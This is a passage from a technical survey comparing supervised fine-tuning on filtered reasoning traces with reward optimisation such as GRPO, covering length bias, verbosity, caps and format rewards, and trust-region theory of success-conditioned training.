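Suppose the developer does separate them, scoring A and C at 1, B at 0.8 for its length, and D at 0. A simple way to use these scores in supervised training is to multiply each trace's loss by its score. The seven kept traces then have a total weight of 2 + 3.2 + 1 = 6.2. Likelihood training fits the model to the weighted mix of traces, so B's 20% lower score only reduces its share of the target from 57% to 52%.

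Reward optimisation with the same scores has a different optimum, which puts no probability on B, because moving probability from B to A raises the average score however little B has left. The model that matches the weighted target scores 0.90 on average, while one that writes only A or C scores 1.

The average score starts at 0.62, below B's score of 0.8, so B's logit initially gets a positive push of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.62) = 0.072. The push turns negative only when the average passes 0.8. A developer who stops training before then could end up with a model that writes B more often than it did at the start.

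Repeated supervised rounds slowly reach the same result. If the developer resamples after each round and applies the same weights, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.8. B falls to 52% of the mix after one round and to about one in eight after ten. With a pass-or-fail score, the multiplier is 1, so repetition doesn't change the odds. Discarding B before training would remove it at once, but that would be the effect of the filter, and the loss would still train the model to copy whatever remained.

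### Long traces supply most of the tokens

In the running example, the two copies of A contain 400 tokens in total, the four copies of B contain 8,000 and C contains 200. When the trainer averages the loss over all 8,600 tokens, B accounts for about 93% of them but 57% of the traces.

This imbalance does not change the best mix for a model that can fit everything, because most of B's tokens affect only how the model continues B once it has started. The imbalance matters more for a small model or a short run, where most of the training signal goes into fitting B's prose.

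A developer can instead average the loss within each trace first, and then across traces. Each trace then counts equally, so a token in B has a tenth of the weight of a token in A. This does change the best mix, because the ideal shares become proportional to the number of copies divided by the length, which gives 59% A, 12% B and 29% C. How the code averages the loss can therefore affect verbosity far more than the mild preference did.

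The token that marks the end of the text matters especially for length. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervised models run on too long partly because the loss treats this marker like any other token, and each trace contains only one. The running example has seven end markers among 8,600 tokens. A model that fit the training traces perfectly would stop where they stop, so the argument applies mainly to models that fit imperfectly.

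Their experiments used models trained on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. One version has fairly short traces from Google's Gemini, and the other has much longer ones from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used another language model to measure what share of each model's wrong answers were excessively long and repetitive. Training on the longer traces raised that share, and the share was also higher in smaller models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the long traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of wrong answers. One answer contained the word "wait" 577 times, repeated a single paragraph 180 times, and never reached a conclusion.

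Models caught in these loops were often close to stopping: at the end of a repeated block, the end marker was among the five most probable next tokens 87.5% of the time. Raising its probability during sampling cut the average output of a 7-billion-parameter s1 model from 4,843 tokens to 1,984, with accuracy unchanged at 77%, so more than half of the text was unnecessary for that accuracy. The comparison of Gemini with DeepSeek isolates the effect of length less well, because the two sets of traces also differ in quality and style.

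### Do trained models copy length?

A cleaner test changes only the length of the traces. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, started from one set of teacher traces and deleted tokens one at a time, always choosing the token whose removal least reduced the likelihood of the remaining trace and answer. They then trained student models on versions that kept different fractions of the text.

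| Fraction of each training trace kept | Tokens the student wrote |
|---|---|
| 100% | 189 |
| 90% | 161 |
| 80% | 148 |
| 70% | 134 |

The students' outputs shrank almost in proportion to their training traces. The deletions removed pronouns and other referring words early and mostly left equations intact, so the students learned to write shorter, clipped text.

Copying a teacher's concise traces can make a model's reasoning much shorter. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, its outputs averaged 3,934 tokens, and every one contained a backtracking phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". The teacher, Kimi K3, was given the correct products and wrote 40,000 concise traces, of which only 10.6% contained such a phrase. After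 SFT on those traces, the student's reasoning averaged 488 tokens, and 12.6% of its traces contained a backtracking phrase.

The researchers then ran a round of filtered fine-tuning, in which they drew eight traces per reaction from the student and trained it on those with the right product. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 38.9%, but the style hardly changed, with backtracking in 13.6% of traces and an average length of 469 tokens. The filter selected only for correct products, so the inherited style remained. The student had also copied the wording of reconsideration without its benefit. When a prompt asked the first-stage student to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve. The researchers identified backtracking by counting phrases from a fixed list, which is only a rough measure of whether a model revises its reasoning.

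*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reward training. Both runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and used the same training problems. SFT used verifier-approved traces from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, while reward training used GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone. The researchers then sampled 100 attempts at each of 80 test problems.

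| Model | Mean tokens per trace | Backtracking events per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7,148 | 24.2 |
| Reward-trained | 7,136 | 23.9 |
| SFT | 8,361 | 14.4 |

Woodward and colleagues attribute the longer SFT traces to imitation of the teacher's verbosity, but their other figures only partly support this. Judging by the size of the training set, the teacher's traces averaged about 5,200 tokens. The SFT model's accuracy and average lengths imply that its correct attempts were about 5,400 tokens long, which is consistent with imitation. But the reward-trained model's correct attempts were just as long, at 5,399 tokens, up from 3,594 before training. Both trained models solved problems that the original could not, and those problems may need longer solutions.

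The difference in the overall averages comes mainly from wrong attempts, which averaged 12,477 tokens after SFT and 9,406 before training. These attempts are more than twice as long as a typical teacher trace, so the model was not just copying the length of its targets. It had trained only on successful traces and may never have learned to stop a failing attempt. Reward training also capped responses at 20,000 tokens, which somewhat discouraged very long attempts. The study is good evidence that SFT changed the model's habits, especially its backtracking, but weaker evidence that the model copied the teacher's length.

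### Oddities and faulty reasoning

Supervised training can also reproduce accidents in the data. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), some of the training traces referred to the answer key, with remarks like "wait—the ground truth says X". A student trained on them corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for its teacher. After the researchers removed the leaked labels from the training data, the rate fell to 0.15.

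Training on truncated reasoning can be worse than training on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), student models learned to operate websites from a teacher's recorded actions and reasoning. A student completed 41.5% of tasks when trained with full reasoning and 33.6% when trained with none. Cutting off each block of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the figure to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8%. The researchers suggest that the students learned to stop reasoning partway through, though they did not test this explanation separately.

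Faulty reasoning gets through an answer-only filter as easily as padding does, and its effect on accuracy is less predictable. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) built question-answering traces with two steps, one that classifies the question and one that quotes the relevant facts from a passage. They trained models on traces with both steps correct, on traces with both steps wrong but the final answer right, and on answers alone.

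| Model and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

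The figures are percentages of correct final answers. Training on wrong traces gave higher accuracy than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in the other four. The models did learn the errors. On CoTemp QA, which asks about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B classified the question correctly 47% of the time after training on correct traces and 20% after training on wrong ones. It could still give the right answer after writing a faulty explanation.

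This weakens the simple argument that faulty targets must produce wrong answers. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning. But the traces were short and followed a fixed template, and the answer was usually somewhere in the passage. Faulty steps may do much more harm in a long mathematical derivation, where each step depends on the one before.

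### When copying the form is the point

Some tasks call for a particular form as well as a correct result. A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually wants a small change to the existing code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human-written fixes. SFT on those fixes taught the model to make small, local edits, but many of these edits did not fix the bug. Reward training with a pass-or-fail test improved accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions in the prompt not to.

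The researchers got both properties by making the reward graded. They trained a second model to estimate the probability that a human had written a given fix, and multiplied the pass-or-fail reward by that estimate. A failed fix still received no reward, and a working fix received more if it resembled a human's. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed close in size to human edits.

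## Does optimising the reward avoid verbosity and bad formatting?

Optimising a pass-or-fail reward does not by itself prevent verbosity or bad formatting, although it is often claimed to because the model no longer has to copy example traces. The reward doesn't penalise padding or odd formats, so developers who want shorter or tidier traces add a term for length or format.

### Caps, penalties and format terms

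The simplest addition is a cap, which scores a trace zero if it runs past a limit of $\tau$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{cap}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct and } |y| \le \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Chaudhry's token limit is a cap of this kind. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on the ten traces of the running example, B's four copies score zero, and only the two copies of A and the one of C pass. The mean reward falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and B's GRPO advantage goes from +0.65 to −0.65. D also gets −0.65, so the update treats B's long correct answers the same as D's wrong ones.

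A length penalty is more gradual. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared each trace with the shortest and longest in its group. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, give the reward for a correct trace as

$$R_{\text{len}}(y) = 1 + \left(0.5 - \frac{|y|-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}\right).$$

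A wrong trace scores zero, or less if its length is in the longer half of the range. If D has 1,000 tokens, A and C score 1.5, B scores 0.5 and D scores 0, which gives B an advantage of −0.25. On a harder problem, where the ten samples are one A, one B and eight copies of D, B's advantage is +0.65. The penalty therefore discourages a long correct answer when short correct ones are common, but reinforces it when correct answers are rare. The cap would give B an advantage of −0.33 on the harder problem.

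A format term adds points for structure. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model with

$$R_{\text{fmt}}(y) = r_{\text{acc}}(y) + r_{\text{format}}(y),$$

where each term is 0 or 1. If only C breaks the format rule, A and B score 2 while C and D score 1. C's advantage drops to −1.22, the same as D's, because a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a right answer in the wrong one. B's advantage rises from +0.65 to +0.82, so the format term makes the verbose answer more attractive.

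GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the size of a length penalty. Suppose that every trace in a group is correct, half of them short with a reward of 1 and half long with a reward of $1-\beta$. The advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive $\beta$, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. *APR* (2026) describes this loss of sensitivity in groups whose traces score alike. Zhao and colleagues point to another ambiguity. If a short wrong trace earns a point for brevity and a long wrong trace earns nothing, a group of those two gets the same advantages as a group with one short right trace and one long wrong one.

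### The length bias in GRPO

Length can also enter through the loss, without any mention of it in the reward. GRPO as usually defined averages over the tokens of each trace before it averages over traces. Each token in trace $i$ therefore has the weight $A_i/|y_i|$. With the pass-or-fail advantages from the running example, the weights are:

| Trace | Advantage | Weight per token at 200 tokens | Weight per token at 2,000 tokens |
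|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.65 | +0.0033 | +0.00033 |
| Wrong | −1.53 | −0.0076 | −0.00076 |

Short correct traces get a stronger push than long ones, and long incorrect traces get a weaker penalty than short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and argued that it explains part of the growth in length that many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, for example, grew steadily throughout training.

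Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the trace's length and also drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open base model, on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correctness. With both methods, traces lengthened as the reward rose. GRPO's traces kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO's did not, and on the test benchmarks Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the experiment does not separate their effects. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless. According to *A First-Principles Derivation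 of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the correction makes gradients noisier.

The biases on right and wrong answers have opposite effects on length, so the net effect depends on how often the model succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that high accuracy leads to shorter outputs and low accuracy to longer ones. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the two biases roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips updates for whole traces. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO training also favours shorter outputs when it uses only right traces and longer ones when it uses only wrong traces.

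In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tracked the lengths of right and wrong test answers separately. Under GRPO, the right answers got only slightly longer, while the wrong ones first became shorter and then grew substantially. A version of filtered fine-tuning that drew fresh samples and trained only on passing traces kept both lengths roughly constant. When the researchers also trained the model to lower the probability of wrong traces, the growth returned.

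GRPO's wrong answers may have grown longer partly through a selection effect, since the problems a model still gets wrong late in training are probably the hardest. But the filtered model also made fewer mistakes during training, and its wrong answers did not lengthen, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The right answers are also a problem for the theory, because they did not get shorter as it predicts (see the table above).

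### Length that follows the window

Tang and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, saw answers grow longer for other reasons. Their first stage of reward training started from a base model that wrote little reasoning. To encourage more, they summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length, and doubled the permitted length every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Accuracy rose, but answers also grew longer on easy questions that the model already solved at the first attempt.

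In a controlled comparison on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters, raising the limit on trace length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward. The extra length was not confined to hard problems. Such a limit caps the longest traces, but the model can still use all the tokens it allows.

Another comparison tested two versions of the format rule. The loose version required only markers around the reasoning. Output length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat, and the outputs contained endless garbled text after the answer. Nothing in the rule required the text to stop. The stricter version also required markers around the answer, followed immediately by the end-of-text token, which removed the problem.

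Tang and colleagues also compared ways of averaging the loss. Summing over tokens made traces longer, while averaging within each trace kept their length flat. This seems to conflict with the results for Dr. GRPO, which also sums over tokens, up to a constant factor, but held length down. The dependence on accuracy may explain part of the conflict, because the same change of divisor can have opposite effects on a model that mostly fails and one that mostly succeeds. The two groups also used different models, clipping rules and rewards, and neither study isolates the cause.

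They used supervised training to shorten the traces. They sampled several traces per problem from the reward-trained model, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model cut any passages it classed as redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these traces. Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points on all seven mathematics benchmarks, for example from 84.2% to 88.1% on AIME 2026. They followed this with more reward training, now averaging the loss within each trace. On AIME problems that the resulting model and four competitors all solved, it used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any competitor.

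### Giving the filter a better criterion

A developer who can reward brevity can also filter training traces for it. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares several methods of each kind on Qwen3-8B, training on 13,000 mathematics problems and testing on seven benchmarks. One filter keeps the shortest correct trace out of eight. Another approach deletes the summary that the model writes between its reasoning and its final answer in each trace.

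The reward in the same study penalises the share of a trace that comes after the first correct answer:

$$R(y) = R_C(y) - \frac{|y| - |y_{\text{first}}|}{|y|}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the reward for correctness and format, and $y_{\text{first}}$ is the trace up to the point where the correct answer first appears. Wrong traces get no penalty. If B reaches the answer at token 200 and spends the other 1,800 checking it, the penalty is 0.9. If it reaches the answer at token 1,900, the penalty is 0.05. The reward therefore penalises long repetition after the answer but not long work before it, which leaves the model free to correct an earlier mistake.

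| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 8,298 |
| SFT on the shortest correct trace | 69.7 | 7,536 |
| SFT with summaries removed | 70.1 | 7,475 |
| Reward with the penalty above | 68.8 | 6,303 |
| Shortest-trace SFT, then that reward | 69.0 | 6,344 |
| Summary-free SFT, then that reward | 68.7 | 5,918 |
| Reward with a cap of 16,000 tokens | 69.8 | 7,633 |
| Reward with a cap of 8,000 tokens | 68.6 | 6,337 |
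| Cap lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 | 66.9 | 5,434 |
| Reward with a Kimi-style penalty | 64.8 | 4,583 |

Both supervised methods shortened traces by about a tenth with no real loss of accuracy. The rewards shortened them more but also reduced accuracy more. The Kimi-style penalty, for example, nearly halved the length, while accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 68.5% to 50.2%. Reward training with a generous cap of 16,000 tokens, which puts hardly any pressure on length, had about the same effect on length as choosing the shortest of eight traces.

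The small effect of the shortest-trace filter makes sense because the filter can only choose among traces the model already writes, and the study applied it once. Keeping only the shortest traces also risks removing examples of recovery from a wrong step, the subject of a theorem on backtracking discussed below.

### Fine-tuning on fresh traces under a length limit

Zhao and colleagues applied a length filter continually. They derived their method, on-policy SFT, by removing parts of GRPO:

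1. They drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model. It protects against errors in a learned reward model, and a verifier and a token count don't need that protection.
2. They drop the division by the standard deviation, because of the ambiguities described above.
3. They drop the baseline, since their models already reason well and only need to favour their shorter solutions.
4. They use a cap as the reward, so each trace has a weight of 1 or 0.

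This leaves the ordinary SFT gradient on traces that are both correct and under the limit, with new samples at every step. Dividing the loss by each trace's own length caused both length and accuracy to collapse to nearly zero after about 250 steps. This is the expected effect of the length bias when training uses only correct answers, because short traces get more weight and no incorrect traces offset that bias. Dividing by the length of the longest trace in the batch instead kept training stable.

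The experiments used two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, trained on a collection of competition problems called DeepScaleR with eight samples per question and a limit of 3,500 tokens. The table compares on-policy SFT with ten existing methods. The figures are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Method | How it shortens traces | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
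|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| CoD | prompt asks for terse steps | 58.3 | 9,527 | 72.6 | 7,178 |
| DEER | stops when the model is confident | 57.1 | 7,480 | 72.4 | 6,248 |
| CRST | SFT on the model's own concise traces | 55.6 | 7,892 | 71.6 | 8,089 |
| TokenSkip | SFT on traces with tokens deleted | 28.7 | 19,378 | 55.6 | 12,838 |
| StepEntropy | SFT on traces with steps skipped | 40.8 | 8,819 | 46.0 | 9,348 |
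| ThinkPrune | reward with a cap | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| O1-Pruner | reward relative to a reference model's length | 57.2 | 4,787 | 72.8 | 7,162 |
| L1 | reward for meeting a requested length | 57.8 | 2,268 | 67.3 | 2,356 |
| ER-RL | higher reward for shorter right answers | 58.3 | 5,811 | 71.7 | 5,472 |
| LASER | bonus based on a target length | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | fresh, correct traces under the limit | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

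On-policy SFT cut length by 79% on the smaller model and 70% on the larger one, and kept accuracy within a point of the original. TokenSkip and StepEntropy did badly. This suggests that a filter should keep whole, fluent traces, and that cutting pieces out of them is risky. *Correct, Concise and Complete* deletes a final summary, which leaves the reasoning intact.

ThinkPrune is the closest comparison because it uses the same kind of criterion inside GRPO. On-policy SFT produced more accurate and shorter responses than ThinkPrune for both models, and took about 30% of the training time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GRPO does damage by penalising right answers that run slightly over the limit. This can't be the full explanation, because giving such an answer zero reward produces the same average update as discarding it, at least for a single problem with fresh samples and no division by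 length. This follows from the identity between REINFORCE and filtered fine-tuning. The difference must come from other parts of GRPO, such as its normalisation, or from the settings of the two runs.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) supports that reading. The researchers trained the same two DeepSeek models by reward, with traces capped at 4,000 tokens. Under standard GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. At the start of training, for nearly half of the problems, all 16 traces scored zero, mostly because they ran over the limit. The researchers normalised advantages over the whole batch, loosened the clipping that had suppressed rare tokens such as "wait", and replaced problems on which every trace got the same score.

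With those changes, the average length fell from 10,499 to 2,466 tokens on the smaller model and from 7,747 to 2,405 on the larger. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 56.7% and from 68.0% to 69.7%, respectively. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with DLER, and the two studies used different sets of benchmarks and evaluation settings. On AIME 2024, which both used, DLER gained 4.6 points on the smaller model and on-policy SFT gained 5.4. On the larger model, DLER gained 0.2 points and on-policy SFT lost 1.4. On-policy SFT's advantage over ThinkPrune is therefore not evidence that supervised training handles length better than well-tuned reward training.

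### Criterion and objective

Whether verbose or oddly formatted answers remain training targets depends first on the criterion used to judge traces. A length cap, a format check and a shortest-trace rule each pass or fail a trace, and a developer can use the result to filter traces or to reward them.

Graded trade-offs are harder to express with a filter, which has to turn the score into a threshold and loses the distinctions on either side of it. Weighting B's loss by a graded score, as in the earlier example, keeps B in the supervised target, while optimising the same score removes it. It is less clear how much the distinctions lost by a filter matter in practice. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried more elaborate length penalties with their improved training method, but these moved models along the trade-off between accuracy and length without improving it, and the plain cap remained competitive.

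Fresh sampling made a larger difference. Zhao and colleagues kept the filter and the 3,500-token limit but collected traces in batches, each covering as many questions as 50 steps of on-policy SFT. They trained the 7B model for one pass over each batch and repeated the process seven times. Although every training trace was correct and under the limit, the model's traces on MATH-500 became only a little shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

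## What is lost when correct traces are collected once and reused?

When correct traces are collected once and reused, only the first training step matches REINFORCE. Later steps move the model towards the success-conditioned distribution of the model that generated the traces. Once the model reaches that distribution, further training on the same traces won't improve it, even if a better model exists. How much is lost through reuse therefore depends on how good that distribution is.

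### A cautious target

Imitating whole traces changes the model one token at a time. Write $p_0$ for the old model and $s$ for the problem together with the text so far. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a trace passes if the old model continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the same probability if the next token is $a$. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned distribution $p_+$ gives that token the probability

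$$p_+(a\mid s) = p_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Suppose that 60% of the old model's continuations from some point in a trace pass, but 90% pass if the next token is "factor", which the model writes 30% of the time. The target raises the probability of "factor" to 0.3 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.45. This change alone would raise the pass rate of the continuations from 60% to about 66%.

Russo proves that $p_+$ is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Among all models within a certain distance of the old one, it has the largest improvement, to a first-order approximation. PPO follows a similar principle, but its developers choose the limit by hand and measure distance differently. Here the distance is the chi-squared divergence,

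$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_a \frac{\big(p(a\mid s)-p_0(a\mid s)\big)^2}{p_0(a\mid s)},$$

and the old model's behaviour determines the limit, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. At each point in the text, action-influence is the variance of $Q(s,a)$ over the old model's possible next tokens, divided by $V(s)^2$. It is large when the choice of token matters a great deal to success, and zero when the choice makes no difference. The limit for whole traces adds up the action-influence at the points that passing traces go through.

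Three quantities are equal at every point: the relative improvement from the new choice of token, the chi-squared distance from the old model, and the action-influence. In the "factor" example, each is about 0.107. None of them can be negative, so a model that matches the target exactly never has a lower pass rate than the old one. When success conditioning fails, it hardly changes the model. Russo suggests checking for this by measuring the distance between the two models on the training traces, which needs no new samples.

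His example is a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. The first lever pays off 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, and the old policy pulls each equally often. The second lever accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so the target pulls it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the 0.505 that the second lever alone would give. A long enough record of pulls would show which lever is better, but imitation makes little use of that information because it only copies each lever's share of the successes.

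The chi-squared limit also tightly restricts how much more likely a rare action can become. If the old model takes an action once in 10,000 times, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the action's probability rise to about 1%, while an equal limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence would allow about 15%. But the limit grows when the rare action strongly affects success. If that action were the only route to success, the action-influence would be about 10,000 and the target would take the action every time. Similar success rates, as in the bandit, limit how far the target can move from the old model.

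### Why an exact copy would pass

With a deterministic verifier, exact imitation works much better for a language model than the bandit suggests. Chance settles the bandit's outcome after the pull, so imitating the winning pulls does not reproduce their outcomes. A language model, however, chooses every token up to the final answer, and the verifier always scores the same trace the same way. The success-conditioned distribution contains only passing traces, so a model that matched it would have a pass rate of 1 on every training problem with a correct sample.

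Suppose the old model opens half its traces with "Let" and half with "First", and that 49.5% of the "Let" traces and 50.5% of the "First" traces pass. As in the bandit, the target barely changes how often each opening appears. But it also changes the later tokens, so that every continuation passes. In Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty set, 95 of the 100 problems had at least one passing trace, so a model that matched the target exactly would score at least 95% on the training problems.

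Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a similar result for a method closely related to filtered fine-tuning, which trains on all the recorded attempts, labelled with their scores, and then conditions the model on a high score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this method finds the best policy if actions have deterministic results and the data include attempts with the best score. Their bound on the remaining error has one term for finite data and one for the limits of the model. The finite-data term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Both terms grow as high-scoring attempts become rarer. In one example, the number of attempts needed rises exponentially with the number of steps, because the policy that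 produced the data almost never takes enough good actions in a row.

Small errors matter because they add up over a long trace. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a model's average supervised loss per trace exceeds the lowest possible value. Russo shows that the pass rate falls short of the target's by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. For text traces on a single problem, the three-part split of the supervised loss given earlier gives a tighter bound that puts the pass rate at $e^{-\Delta}$ or higher. An excess of 0.001 per token over 2,000 tokens gives $\Delta=2$, which guarantees a pass rate of only 14%, while an excess of 0.00001 per token would guarantee 98%. These are worst cases, since much of the excess may come from harmless differences in wording.

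Filtered fine-tuning must therefore fall short because of limited capacity, too few samples, or poor transfer to new problems. Success on the training problems is weak evidence of transfer, because a model could achieve it by memorising one correct trace for each problem.

### One style for two problems

A small constructed example shows how limited capacity makes the two objectives diverge. A model can write in style U or style V, and its only parameter is $q$, the probability of U. The same $q$ applies to two problems. U passes both, while V passes only the second. Average success is therefore $(1+q)/2$, which is 0.75 at a starting value of $q=0.5$.

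Suppose the developer draws four samples per problem, two in each style. On the first problem, the two U traces pass. On the second, all four traces pass. The training set then has four U traces and two V traces, and the average log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac23\log q + \tfrac13\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q=2/3$. Average success rises to 0.83 and stops there. Below $q=2/3$ the supervised gradient and the reward gradient both raise $q$, but above it the two V traces pull $q$ back down. Longer training, or more samples from the same old model, would leave the optimum where it is. Reward optimisation has no such stopping point, because average success keeps rising with $q$ until $q=1$, where the model passes both problems every time.

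| Training | Probability of U | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One round of filtering | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Two rounds | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Three rounds | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Four rounds | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Reward optimisation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This model can't adapt its style to the problem, so choosing a style is again a bandit problem. U always succeeds, and V succeeds half the time, depending on the problem. By Russo's identity, the relative gain from the first round of filtering equals the action-influence, which is (0.25/0.75)², or about 0.11. Average success therefore rises by 11%, from 0.75 to 0.83. If the two styles had instead solved 50.5% and 49.5% of a large problem set, one round of filtering would have moved $q$ only from 0.5 to 0.505.

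A more flexible model could use U on the first problem and keep both styles on the second, and would then pass both every time. On a new problem, though, it would have to generalise from a training set in which a third of the traces use V. If the new problem needs U, the model could still use V and fail.

### Easy problems supply most of the traces

The second problem in this example supplies twice as many training traces as the first because it is easier. When a developer samples every problem the same number of times, the expected number of traces kept is proportional to the pass rate. Chaudhry's hard problems supplied an average of about 17 traces each, and the easy and medium problems about 112 each.

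Pass rates vary widely across the problems in real sets. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the DeepMath mathematics problems and nearly always failed about 18%. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a widely used training set whose makers sampled solutions to the MATH problems and kept the correct ones. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels contains the most problems, but in the part of MetaMathQA that they studied, it supplied only 10.5% of the traces, and 51.1% of its problems had no new solution.

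Despite this skew, pooled traces still match REINFORCE on the first step, and the two differ only later. As reward training brings an easy problem's pass rate close to 1, the average gradient from that problem goes to zero, and problems the model still gets wrong supply more of the signal. A fixed set keeps its majority of traces from easy problems throughout training. Chaudhry's GRPO runs on the mixed-difficulty set show the change under reward training. Groups in which all eight traces got the same reward had no effect on training, and their share rose from 26–29% over the first 25 steps to 61–70% over the final 25.

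### Sampling hard problems more

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of traces kept for each problem. Chaudhry used no cap, and suggests that a cap might have narrowed GRPO's lead, most of which came from hard test problems. If every problem with a passing trace had counted equally, the hard ones would have made up about 31% of the training signal instead of 7.5%, assuming the five problems without a passing trace were all hard.

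Chaudhry did test a different selection rule, which kept only the 73 problems that the base model had passed between one and seven times in eight tries. Filtered fine-tuning on these problems scored 2.7 points lower than on the full set, a difference close to the variation between machines. The rule removed 20 of the 34 hard problems but only 7 of the 33 easy ones, and the number of traces per problem still depended on the pass rate, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of caps.

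A cap can't supply correct traces for a problem that has none, so Tong and colleagues sampled hard problems for longer. They built two training sets, one aiming for 40 correct traces per problem and the other for a number proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest. Each set had about 590,000 traces, all from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which solves about 90% of a sample of MATH test problems at least once when given more than 100 tries at each. When they trained four other models, both sets gave better average results across six mathematics benchmarks than an equally large set with the usual skew. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that uses less compute, with 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 and finally 100 at harder ones.

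Giving every problem equal weight also changes the objective, which can lower the average pass rate. Suppose a model uses the same $q$ for ten problems, six that only U solves and four that only V solves, and starts at $q=0.9$. Its average pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. With equal weights, the likelihood is highest at $q=0.6$, where the average pass rate is 0.52. With pooled traces, it is highest at about $q=0.93$, where the average pass rate is slightly above 0.58. Equal weighting approximates the log pass rate, which falls without limit as any one problem's pass rate goes to zero, so it preserves some success on the V problems but lowers the average. Russo's guarantee covers the pooled version, because pooling conditions on success over the whole problem set.

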